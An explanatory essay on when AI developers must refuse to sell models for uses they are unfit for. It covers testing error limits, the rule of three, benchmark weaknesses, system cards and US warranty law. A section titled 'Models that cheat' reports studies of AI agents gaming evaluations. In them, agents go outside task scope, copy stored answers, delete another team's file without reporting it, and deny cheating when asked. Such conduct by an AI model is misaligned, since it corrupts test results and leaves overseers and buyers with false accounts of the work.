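# When AI developers should refuse uses their models are not fit for

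## What a duty to refuse would require

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. Their buyers range from students to defence ministries, and many never tell the company what they use the model for. Some uses are high-stakes: someone could lose their life, health, liberty or livelihood because of an error. No model is reliable at everything, and the company that trained it has usually measured its weaknesses more thoroughly than any buyer could. At some point that knowledge may oblige the company to turn a buyer away, even one who knows about the weakness and wants to go ahead. This became a public dispute in 2026, when Anthropic refused terms that the US Department of War demanded, but the same problem comes up in much more routine sales.

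The developer is the company that trains a model and supplies it, directly or through others. The customer is the organization that buys access to the model and uses it. A model is fit for a stated use if, together with the checks around it, it works reliably enough given the harm an error would cause.

### From the developer to the people affected

Older AI systems were mostly built for one task. A bank would commission a model to score loan applications, for example, and both the bank and the builder knew from the start what the model was for. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the two sides often build such a system together, so both know or can at least foresee the possible harms. The developer of a general-purpose model trains it on broad data, designs it to produce many kinds of output and sets a price before buyers work out what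 to do with it.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the resulting chain. An intermediary adapts the developer's model for a particular purpose, typically on a cloud company's servers. There may be several intermediaries, working in sequence or in parallel. The next party is the user, often a firm or public body with its own legal obligations. The last is the person who experiences the result but had no part in producing it.

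In a hypothetical case, a developer offers its model through a cloud platform. A software firm, the integrator, builds the model into a product that transcribes calls to emergency call centres and ranks them by urgency. A county buys the product. A man whose wife has collapsed calls the county's emergency number and waits. He has no contract with anyone in the chain and does not know the model exists.

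The labels for these roles vary. Reed and colleagues call the integrator the "deployer", but in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, that word means the customer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts three roles under the Act: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system, and the deployer. A deployer who substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose can become a provider in law, taking on the legal burden without gaining any more knowledge of the model.

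### What each side knows

Neither developers nor users can judge alone whether a model is fit for a use. As Reed and colleagues put it, developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but not how people will use them. Users understand their own use best but may not know about failures that someone further up the chain has already found. In the call-centre case, the developer may have test results showing that the model underrates a stroke when the caller describes it in Spanish. The county knows that a third of its callers speak Spanish and that at night a single dispatcher checks the rankings. Anyone who had all of these facts would worry, but nobody has them all.

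Reed and colleagues give several reasons why the knowledge isn't passed on. Companies keep some of it to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. Other risks come from the way the parts interact, and appear only once the customer starts using the whole system. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) borrows a phrase from Cobbe and colleagues (2023), the "accountability horizon", for how little a company can see beyond its own contractual partners. The developer in the example deals with the cloud platform, and the platform deals with the software firm, so the county is beyond the developer's horizon.

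This picture fits self-service sales, where anyone with a credit card gets access, but it fits negotiated sales badly. A developer whose engineers spend three months installing a model in a call centre knows what the call centre does, and a customer who describes the use in its request for bids has supplied the missing half of the information. A duty to refuse an unfit use makes sense only where the developer has both halves. That probably happens more often than one would expect from diagrams of the supply chain, because large institutions, which have many of the highest-stakes uses, tend to negotiate.

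Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, with the regulated user still primarily responsible. On that approach, the county has the main responsibility for its ambulances, and the developer shares responsibility to the extent that it knew of the weakness and could have done something about it.

### Unfitness, misuse and objections of principle

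Developers' superior knowledge of a model's failures supports only one of their reasons for turning customers away, which is that the model is unfit and will do the job badly. The call-ranking product is an example of such unfitness.

Misuse is a different problem, because the model does a harmful job well. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that lure people to a malicious page or attachment. The email itself is ordinary. The malicious content is in the page or attachment, which the model never receives, so the only way to make the model refuse phishing would be to make it refuse to write emails.

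A developer can also object on principle to a use that may be lawful and that the model would perform perfectly. The developer might decline to help a police force identify everyone at a peaceful demonstration, even if the model never misidentified anyone.

One way to distinguish objections based on unfitness, misuse and principle is to imagine that the model no longer makes errors. The objection based on unfitness disappears. The objection to misuse gets stronger, because a fraudster would have a better tool, and the objection of principle does not change. This test is useful because real refusals often combine these objections. An engineer may oppose a weapon that selects its own targets because the model misidentifies people, while a colleague opposes it because no machine should decide to kill. Both might sign the same letter today, but they would disagree once the error rate fell far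 enough.

The difference also affects how much deference a developer deserves. A claim of unfitness is about errors in a particular setting, and the developer has evidence for it that the customer lacks. The customer can respond with its own tests, and the claim may not hold for the next model. But the developer has no special evidence about whether the police should identify demonstrators. It may still be right to refuse, but it needs an argument that doesn't rest on the model being unfit.

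Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at a model alone, because so much depends on where people use it. They wrote mainly about misuse. They thought the argument was weaker for accidents, and they set aside overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, where they agreed that studying the model makes sense. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. That seems right for fitness. How often a model underrates the urgency of a stroke is a property of the model that a developer can measure, but whether that rate is tolerable depends on the dispatcher, the time of day and what happens to calls at the bottom of the list.

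### Testing, warning, refusing

If the worry is that a model is unfit for a use, its developer might owe any of three things. People who argue about "responsibility" often have different ones in mind.

Under a duty to test, someone has to run the model on recorded Spanish-language calls before the call centre goes live and count the strokes that it ranks too low. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) divides this work by who has the information, or could get it. Developers do the testing that needs direct access to the model or its training data, such as tests of the limits of its knowledge. Companies downstream use the results and ask for more when they need it. The profile is voluntary, but US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, and a published standard can be evidence of what is reasonable.

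A duty to warn is an obligation to tell the customer or user about a known danger or limitation. To satisfy it, the developer writes to the integrator and the county that, by its count, the model ranks one stroke in eight too low when the caller speaks Spanish. The county can still go ahead with the purchase, perhaps adding a second dispatcher or keeping Spanish-language calls away from the model.

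A duty to refuse is an obligation not to supply the model for a use it is not fit for, even to a customer who has been warned. If the county reads the letter, has no money for a second dispatcher, and plans to let the rankings decide who waits, a developer with this duty would still have to refuse, despite the county's informed consent. The main argument for such a duty is that a warning protects only people who can act on it, and the man on the telephone never saw the letter.

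There is also a serious case against a duty to refuse. A developer that refuses wrongly may leave the call centre with something worse, such as one exhausted dispatcher and no ranking. It also overrides a public body that knows more about how to run an ambulance service. A duty to warn carries much less of this danger, which is a good reason to treat refusal as the exception.

The duties also depend on one another. If a developer has to warn or refuse only when it knows of a weakness, it has a reason not to look. Narayanan and Kapoor described this incentive in misuse testing, where a developer that builds a thorough hacking test may have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use for hacking, so it is better off not finding out. The same incentive applies to stroke calls, so much depends on what counts as knowing.

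### How much the developer has to know

"The developer knew" can mean several things in law. The simplest is actual knowledge, which means awareness of the fact. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions that US states have enacted with local variations, uses "knowledge" only in this sense.

Reason to know is a lower standard than actual knowledge. Under *Notice; Knowledge* (New York State Senate, 2014), a section of New York's version of the Code, a person has notice of a fact if the circumstances they already know about give them reason to know that it exists. A saleswoman who has read both the county's description of its callers and the developer's list of weak languages has reason to know of the danger, even if she never compared the two. This lower standard is enough for the implied warranty of fitness, a promise that the law can read into a sale when the seller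 has reason to know what the buyer wants the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller.

Fraud on the government requires more, because the false claim must be made knowingly. The False Claims Act, which lets the United States recover money from those who cheat it, defines "knowing" as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard (U.S. Code, 2010). The Supreme Court explained these terms in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). Deliberate ignorance covers a defendant who is aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoids checking. A developer that cancels its Spanish-language test the week before signing, because nobody wants the result on file, is at least close to this. Reckless disregard covers a defendant who is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and makes it anyway. A developer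 might do this if it has alarming early results but bills a federal agency for a model it says "works equally well in all languages".

The Court also held that the test is what the defendant itself believed. The defendants were pharmacy companies whose lawyers argued that a reasonable company could have read the pricing rule in a way that made the claims true. The justices unanimously rejected that as a complete defence. A developer that makes an honest mistake about a model's reliability has therefore not committed fraud. But if an internal message shows that the developer believed the product would never work, it may not be able to defend itself by arguing that outside experts would have found its sales claim plausible.

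These phrases vary in meaning between statutes. In a separate chapter on false claims, the U.S. Code defines "knows or has reason to know" by the same three states of mind, which makes it harder to prove than the similar commercial phrase.

At a large developer, the people who find the weakness may never meet the people who make the sale. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, information that an organisation has received counts in a transaction from the time it reaches the individual handling that transaction, or from the time it would have reached that individual if the organisation had exercised due diligence. Due diligence means keeping, and reasonably following, "reasonable routines for communicating significant information" to that person. So a developer cannot safely leave its evaluation team's findings where the sales team won't see them. But an employee need not pass information on unless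 doing so is part of the job, or unless the employee has reason to know about the sale and to know that the information would materially affect it.

### The lack of a general statute

No general federal or state statute in the United States requires an AI developer to refuse a customer because the model is unfit for the customer's purpose. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, came closest, but it covered only catastrophes. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model, roughly one at the leading edge of computing power and cost, if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least a hundred people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. The harm also had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting without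 meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The act would not have applied to a call centre where three patients died because of bad rankings.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the act on March 27, 2026, that dropped even that ban on deployment, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and relies on disclosure, like the California law that legislators modelled it on. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must publish a frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The amended act also preserves every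 duty that developers have under other law, and those duties may matter more for unfit uses than the act itself. For instance, a published list of intended uses could become evidence in an ordinary dispute about what a developer had led a customer to expect.

English law starts from a similar gap. Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out the position in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed body. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, they expect contract to settle most questions of liability and negligence to apply where there is no contract. The maker of a narrow tool, such as one that reads medical scans, may owe a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect, and harmful. The developer of a general-purpose model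 is unlikely to owe one for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses". Excluding insufficiently tested uses is sensible if it refers to customers who skip their own tests, but if it also covers tests the developer chose not to run, it rewards developers for not testing. Foreseeability is also much easier to show once a customer has told the developer exactly what the model is for.

Anyone who thinks that developers sometimes have a duty to refuse must therefore base it on other sources: contract and negligence law, the rules on selling to governments, the regulation of medical products, and ethics where the law gives no answer. A developer first tests whether its model is fit for the stated use. If it isn't, or nobody can tell, the developer works out what it would be promising by making the sale, and then whether a warning would be enough. If the buyer is a government or medical organization,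 the developer also has to check the special rules that apply before going further. If the law would still allow the sale, the developer has to decide whether it ought to make it. If it decides not to, it has to choose how to decline, since it can exclude one use in the contract without turning the customer away altogether. The last and hardest decision is what to do if the customer hears the reasons and still insists.

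## Testing whether a model is fit for a particular use

Developers can test a general-purpose model for one stated use, but not for every use, because buyers keep thinking of new ones. Suppose a federal agency wants a model to decide 100,000 disability benefit claims a year without human review. The developer and the agency first have to describe the use and decide how many errors they can tolerate. They then run the model on representative cases, test the whole arrangement including any human reviewers, compare the results with what the agency does now, and record what they found. They have to set the error limit before they see the results, because people who have seen the results can usually find a limit that the model meets.

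### What counts as an error, and how many are too many

"Deciding disability claims" is too vague a description to test a model against. A usable description covers what the model receives (typed forms, scanned medical records, letters in several languages), what it produces, what happens next and who can correct a mistake. In this case, the model reads the file and approves or denies the claim, and the agency sends denial letters without anyone there having read the file. The claimant can appeal, but an appeal can take months, and someone too ill to fill in the first form properly may not manage a second. The right to appeal therefore reduces the harm less than one might expect.

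If the model wrongly approves an applicant, the agency loses money, and if it wrongly denies one, a disabled person is left without an income. Each error rate needs its own limit, because a developer can easily lower one by letting the other rise. For example, a model that approved everyone would make no wrongful denials but would approve every ineligible applicant.

The agency decides to tolerate wrongful denials in 0.1% of claims, or 100 people a year. It could get this figure by dividing what it saves on each claim by the harm of an error. If the model saves $60 a claim, and the agency puts the harm of a wrongful denial at $60,000 in lost benefits, lost housing and worse health, the savings equal the harm at one wrongful denial per 1,000 claims. This rate is at best an upper limit, because the agency gets the savings while the claimants suffer the harm, and because $60,000 is a guess about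 losses that could include someone's life.

The percentage also needs a stated denominator. If 40,000 of the claimants qualify, 100 wrongful denials are 0.1% of all claims but 0.25% of the people entitled to benefits. Either is legitimate, but the contract has to specify which one it uses. The calculations below use all claims.

### The rule of three

The developer runs the model on 500 randomly chosen past claims and finds no wrongful denials. That result is much too weak for this use, though it sounds perfect.

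Suppose the model's true rate of wrongful denials is p. If the cases are independent, the chance that the model makes no wrongful denials in n cases is (1 − p)^n. After n cases with no wrongful denials, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. When p is small, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

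For 500 cases the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. Over 100,000 claims a year, the agency can't rule out as many as 600 wrongful denials, six times its limit. The true number may be far lower, or even zero. But finding no wrongful denials in 500 cases hardly distinguishes a good model from a bad one, because a model that wrongly denied 0.3% of claims, three times the limit, would still pass the test 22% of the time.

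To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 cases without a wrongful denial. Even a model that wrongly denies 0.05% of claims, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing that test. Allowing for one error raises the number of cases needed to about 4,750, and allowing for two raises it to about 6,300. The developer should decide how many errors to allow before testing begins. If it finds an error and adjusts the model, it should test on new cases, because rerunning the old ones would show only whether the model now handles those cases correctly.

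Every test case also needs a right answer, and the agency can't use its past decisions for this because some of them were wrong. It could have two experienced examiners decide each claim independently and a third settle their disagreements. If even 1% of the resulting answers are wrong, 30 cases in 3,000 will have wrong answers, ten times the number of wrongful denials the test is meant to detect. So someone will have to reread every case where the model and the examiners disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

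### Correlated errors and a changed case mix

The rule of three assumes that each case is drawn independently from the claims the model will later decide. Developers often break this assumption to save money. Suppose a developer collects 300 real claims instead of 3,000 and writes ten variants of each, changing the names, ages and phrasing. A model that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the other nine too, so those nine add less information than nine new claims would.

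A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly errors within a group are correlated. With ten variants in each group and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 3,000 cases are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.55%, or 550 people a year.

Drawing real claims at random fixes this problem for the average rate, but it doesn't change how errors are distributed once the model is in use. Human examiners make different mistakes, so a claimant who is unlucky with one might have done better with another. A model that misreads a certain kind of medical record will misread it in every office. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small randomised trial, offers some evidence of this. In 3 of its 18 emergency scenarios,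 every team of students with access to a language model chose a wrong answer, while the answers of the teams without one varied. A hundred wrongful denials produce the same error rate whether they are scattered at random or all hit people with the same rare disease, but the second pattern is harder to defend and may well be unlawful discrimination.

The test also gives a much weaker guarantee for small groups than its overall result suggests. If 300 of the 3,000 test claims have records in Spanish and the model makes no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate for such claims is 3/300, or 1%.

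The mix of claims can change as well. Suppose the model wrongly denies 0.02% of claims with typed records and 0.5% of those with handwritten ones, and handwritten records make up 10% of the total. The overall rate is 0.068%, which is within the limit. Then the agency clears a backlog from rural clinics, and the share of handwritten records rises to 30%. The overall rate becomes 0.164%, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer that has only the average can't predict this. If it has results for each type of record, it can tell the agency which changes would make the model unfit, and the agency can watch for them.

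### Reviewers, the present system and the record

If the model is not accurate enough on its own, the agency may offer to have a person check each denial. Suppose the model wrongly denies 0.5% of 100,000 claims a year. Reviewers who catch four in five of those errors would reduce wrongful denials from 500 to 100. But that catch rate is an assumption about the reviewers, and the developer cannot measure it by testing the model.

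Research in medicine suggests caution about such assumptions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of people and AI working together in health care. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the team outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams also did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other, as the agency is proposing. In the trauma trial, the students with a language model often deferred to it and talked less among themselves.

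*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends asking whether physicians do better with AI than without it, and under what conditions, rather than comparing the AI with physicians. For the agency, that means mixing a few hundred known wrongful denials into the reviewers' ordinary work, giving them no more time per file than they will have in practice, and counting how many they catch. Reviewers who know they are being tested, or who see an error in every third file, will probably be more alert than they would be in the eighth month of the job.

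A model that fails the agency's limit may still be better than the present system. Suppose the agency's examiners now wrongly deny 2% of claims, and the upper bound on the model's rate is 0.6%. Even if that exceeds the agency's limit, the model would spare at least 1,400 people a year from wrongful denial, and a developer that refused to supply it would leave them worse off. The agency then has a good reason to raise its limit, provided that it says so openly and that the examiners' 2% comes from the same kind of cases and the same answer key. But the agency can usually do more than choose between the model and the examiners. The model could approve the clear cases and pass everything else to an examiner, so that it never denies anyone. It might still do some harm indirectly if examiners began to treat a referral as a sign of a weak claim, but the agency can test for that too.

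The record should identify the model and its settings, the dates, the source of the cases, the limit agreed beforehand and every run, including the bad ones. A model's name alone doesn't identify it. *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, a dental study from July 2026, tested three consumer chatbots in repeated sessions and recorded the displayed model name each time. The names never changed, but the vendors don't disclose whether the model behind a name stays fixed. The agency's buyers can ask the developer to freeze the version or to announce every change. Without either commitment, nobody can tell how long the result of a 3,000-case test remains valid.

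### Why benchmark scores are a poor substitute

Testing a model for a particular use takes time. The developer already has scores from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of marking, but even a high score can't settle whether the model is fit for that use.

Current scores are high. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested a range of models on 1,273 questions in October 2026. The best, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 96.86% correctly and got 40 wrong, or about 3%. If deciding disability claims were exactly as hard as answering exam questions, and every error were a wrongful denial, the model's rate of wrongful denials would be about thirty times the agency's limit. The more serious problem is that nobody knows how an exam score translates into decisions on real files.

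A model can perform well when tested alone but poorly when people use it. The best-known evidence is a randomised study led by the University of Oxford, in which Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of ten medical situations. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever source they liked. When the models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and were no better than the control group at identifying conditions or choosing what to do next. Much of the gap arose because people left out symptoms or didn't pick out the right suggestion from those the chatbot offered.

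The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now several generations old, and newer ones do better. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested ten models in more than 12,000 health care conversations. The strongest models reliably escalated clear emergencies and met the standard for clinical safety in the vast majority of conversations. But they fell short on triage (judging how urgently someone needs care) and sometimes told patients that an action had succeeded without checking whether it had.

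The closest 2026 successor with real patients is *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment in which researchers gave some people access to a chatbot before a medical visit and then examined the clinical records. The paper reports that the chatbot favoured diagnostic tests and was cautious about medication, and that access to it affected what resulted from the visits. The degree of caution varied widely between models from different developers, which the researchers attribute to design choices because the medical evidence is the same for all of them. An exam with one correct answer per question is unlikely to reveal this kind of tendency. The clinical records don't show whether patients were better off, because a well-prepared patient may seek less follow-up care even if the quality of care is unchanged.

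A test that looks more like real use can still mislead. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 short case descriptions, each presented under 16 conditions. The product recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, although it recognised classic ones such as stroke. When friends or family in the case description played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so they provide less evidence than 960 independent responses would.

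A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), showed how much of such a number can come from the test itself. The researchers tested five leading models on 17 scenarios, once in the original rigid format and once with messages written as a patient might write them. On a single case, changing only the format of the answer could move a model's score from 0% to 100%. Much of the apparent failure in natural conversation arose when free-text answers were converted back into a fixed scale of urgency. The researchers conclude that the effect of the format needs to be measured too, not that natural conversation eliminates the failures.

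A rigid answer format is less of a problem for the disability agency than for a health chatbot, because the agency needs a one-word decision and the format is therefore realistic. A developer testing a product that talks to worried people has to use conversations of several turns, closer to what *Testing the Black Box* (2026) proposes. In one such test, a patient might keep minimising chest pain while the tester checks whether the model goes along with the patient.

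Weak benchmarks are common even in the research literature. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences to see whether each measured what it was supposed to measure. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger ones. The review covers papers up to 2024 and counts what researchers reported, which is a rough guide to quality. But a developer relying on a benchmark for a high-stakes use should at least be able to explain how the benchmark relates to that use.

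### Models that cheat

Another reason to distrust a good score is that the model may have earned it by cheating. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on cheating in its own evaluations. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The institute used an automated monitor to check records of the models' actions, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some instances. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

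NIST, the US standards institute, describes a form of cheating that could easily spoil the disability test. In "solution contamination", an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own) solves a problem with information it would not have in the realistic setting. The disability agency's test cases are old claims whose decisions are stored somewhere. If the model can search the agency's files during the test, it may find those decisions and copy them. It would then score very well, but the score would not measure how it handles claims that nobody has decided yet.

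A model can also keep cheating after a customer buys it. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

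These numbers help in choosing between models, but an agency can't use them directly in its own calculation, because the scenarios are few and don't involve disability claims. Each variant runs five times, but repeating a scenario adds less information than writing a new one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to developers. Still, scores ranging from under 1% to over 60% differ far too much for noise to explain, and a buyer who looked only at capability scores would miss the difference. In a benefits office, the equivalent of the deleted file might be a difficult claim that an agent closes as "incomplete" to meet a quota.

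An agency that splits the work among several agents has another reason to test them together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a developer tests one agent on 3,000 claims and then supplies fifty that read one another's work, the test results may not hold for the group.

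### What system cards and test logs can prove

Suppose the developer has run the 3,000-case test, and the model has wrongly denied nine claims. At that rate, 0.3%, it would wrongly deny about 300 people a year. The developer now has a dated record of the result, and if it sells the model anyway, a claimant's lawyer may one day read that record.

Lawyers already use developers' published test results in this way. In a system card, a developer describes how a system performs, its known limitations and how the developer tested it. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* explains that these cards serve mainly as evidence, although a false or misleading card can itself create liability. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after long use of ChatGPT cite OpenAI's own documentation to argue that the company knew of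 the risk. OpenAI cites the same documentation to show that it tested the system and built safeguards. The case was still in pretrial proceedings when the article appeared, so no court had yet decided how much weight the documents deserve.

A card is good evidence that the developer knew of a general weakness by a certain date. It can also count against the customer. Business Law Today gives the example of OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, which reports slightly lower scores than the previous model's on avoiding disallowed output when the input includes an image. Someone might argue that the maker of a companion app should have known from this that the model was unsuitable. That argument seems weak, because OpenAI describes the differences as minor and not statistically significant. It would be stronger if a card reported that the model missed one emergency in eight.

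Cards are much weaker evidence about a particular use. Developers often test the model offline, without the other safeguards it would have in a product. A card may also be out of date, or describe a version that the customer never had. Above all, it usually has no results for disability claims or emergency calls in Spanish. To prove that the developer knew its model was unfit for the agency, a lawyer would need both the card and evidence of what the developer knew about the agency, such as the request for bids or the notes of a sales meeting.

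Internal test logs can fill some of these gaps by showing which cases the developer ran, what went wrong, who received the results and whether the public summary left anything out. Business Law Today points out that courts can order companies to hand over such records, and that any difference between them and the public statements will be central to a case. In the disability example, the developer would find it very hard to explain an email reporting the nine wrongful denials to the sales team before the contract was signed.

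A log that records a weakness doesn't prove that the weakness caused a particular person's denial, which may have come from a lost document. Nor does a clean log prove that the model was fit. The developer with 500 clean cases can truthfully tell a court that it never saw a wrongful denial. But the other side can answer that the developer had reason to know its test was too small, because professional testers know that 500 clean cases can't show that wrongful denials stay within a 0.1% limit.

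### The incentive not to test

This brings back the worry that a duty resting on knowledge rewards developers for not looking. Suppose two developers sell equally good models, both of which wrongly deny 0.3% of claims. One tests its model on 3,000 claims, finds nine wrongful denials, and now has to warn the agency, withdraw or explain the log in court. The other runs a demonstration on 100 claims. It has a 74% chance of seeing no wrongful denials, and can then truthfully say that it tested the model and knows of none. If the law punished developers only for what they actually knew, the second would be better off and would probably win the contract.

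Under US law, a company can be liable even without actual knowledge. The False Claims Act also covers deliberate ignorance, and negligence law judges a company by what a reasonable one would have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that a weather warning could have saved. A court could likewise compare the cost of testing a model with the losses that testing could have prevented. If expert answers cost $200 a claim, a 3,000-case test costs $600,000. The 200 wrongful denials a year above the agency's limit come to $12 million, at the agency's own figure of $60,000 each.

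This reply is strong when the developer knows what the model will be used for and an obvious test exists. It is weaker when nobody has established what counts as a reasonable test, which is still true of most uses of general-purpose models. It also depends on a court finding that the developer owed the claimants a duty of care.

Kierans and colleagues also argue that documentation is worth its cost. They take the phrase "strategic overlooking" from research on Japan's nuclear industry, where formal compliance left room to ignore uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They cite other research, with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. An article in Business Law Today makes a similar point, that the greatest legal exposure may come from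 failing to act on a known risk rather than from identifying it. Both arguments are plausible, but they might not reassure a developer's lawyer. AI developers mostly lack the nuclear industry's licences and inspectors, and records help a company only if it acted on what it found, which a developer that found nine wrongful denials and still wants the contract has not done.

Outside testers also reduce the problem, because a developer can't easily claim ignorance of a result that Gray Swan or the UK institute has published about its model. But these testers look at general behaviour and are unlikely to test a model on 3,000 claims at a benefits office.

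The most promising reply is a rule that, for high-stakes uses, a developer may not supply a model until there is adequate evidence that it is fit. The developer with the 100-case demonstration would then gain nothing from its ignorance, because it would have to run the larger test or give up the sale. The rule would delay some useful models, and small developers would find the tests harder to afford. Requiring fewer cases where an error does less harm would ease both problems. The agency could adopt the rule without waiting for a legislature by writing the limit, the number of cases and the answer key into its request for bids, and by paying for part of the test. A developer could still avoid checking the results for a group of claimants the request didn't mention, so the agency would also have to ask for separate results on the groups it worries about most.

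## When a sale promises that the model is fit

A benefits agency can enforce its error limit if the limit is written into the contract. Many buyers instead describe their problem to a salesperson, who recommends a product, and sign the standard terms. A US court may still find that the seller gave them an implied warranty of fitness, which is the closest thing in ordinary sales law to a rule against selling a model for the wrong job.

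### How the promise arises

The warranty comes from section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code. Under the District of Columbia's version, *§ 28:2-315* of the D.C. Code, the seller must have reason to know, at the time of the contract, the particular purpose for which the buyer needs the goods and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose or supply something suitable. The official comment adds that the buyer must actually be relying on the seller, but doesn't have to state the purpose or the reliance if the circumstances make them plain.

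A case about a sawmill shows how little the buyer has to say. Paul Lewis ran a mill in Cove, Arkansas, and in 1964 he installed second-hand hydraulic equipment. He asked Frank Rowe, the local Mobil dealer, for the right fluid. Rowe didn't know which fluid that was, so he asked what kind of system Lewis had. Lewis told him the type of pump, and they discussed it no further. Rowe passed the request to Mobil and supplied what it recommended, a mineral oil without additives. The oil foamed, overheated and changed colour, and the system broke down after about six months. Over the next two years Lewis went through six new pumps while Mobil kept supplying the same oil. Then a Mobil engineer visited the mill for the first time and switched it to an oil with additives, and the trouble stopped.

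Mobil argued that Lewis had never asked for additives and hadn't told it enough to work out that he needed them. Judge Gibson rejected this argument in *Lewis v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1971) because Lewis had made it clear that the oil was for his own system and that he didn't know what it required. If Mobil needed more information, "it was incumbent upon Mobil to get it before making its recommendation". The federal appeals court held Mobil liable for breach of warranty but ordered a new trial on the amount of the $89,250 award, because the jury had allowed too much for lost profits.

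A developer whose staff recommend a model for ranking emergency calls is in much the same position as Mobil. If an obvious question would have revealed that the county has Spanish-speaking callers, the developer can't defend itself by saying the county never mentioned them. A developer that sells access through a web page usually has no reason to know the buyer's purpose, and so gives no warranty that the model is fit for it. The software firm that built the call-ranking product knows exactly what the county wants, and may owe the county a warranty that the developer never gave anyone.

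Large buyers are more likely to have trouble proving reliance. According to the official comment, a buyer who insists on a particular brand is not relying on the seller's judgment. The same may be true of an agency that asks for one named model because its chief technologist likes it. The comment also makes an exception for buyers who supply the technical specifications. An agency that sets a limit on wrongful denials should still be able to show reliance, since it has specified the result and left the method to the developer. If it also dictates the model, the prompts and the settings, it is no longer relying on the developer's judgment, as the warranty requires.

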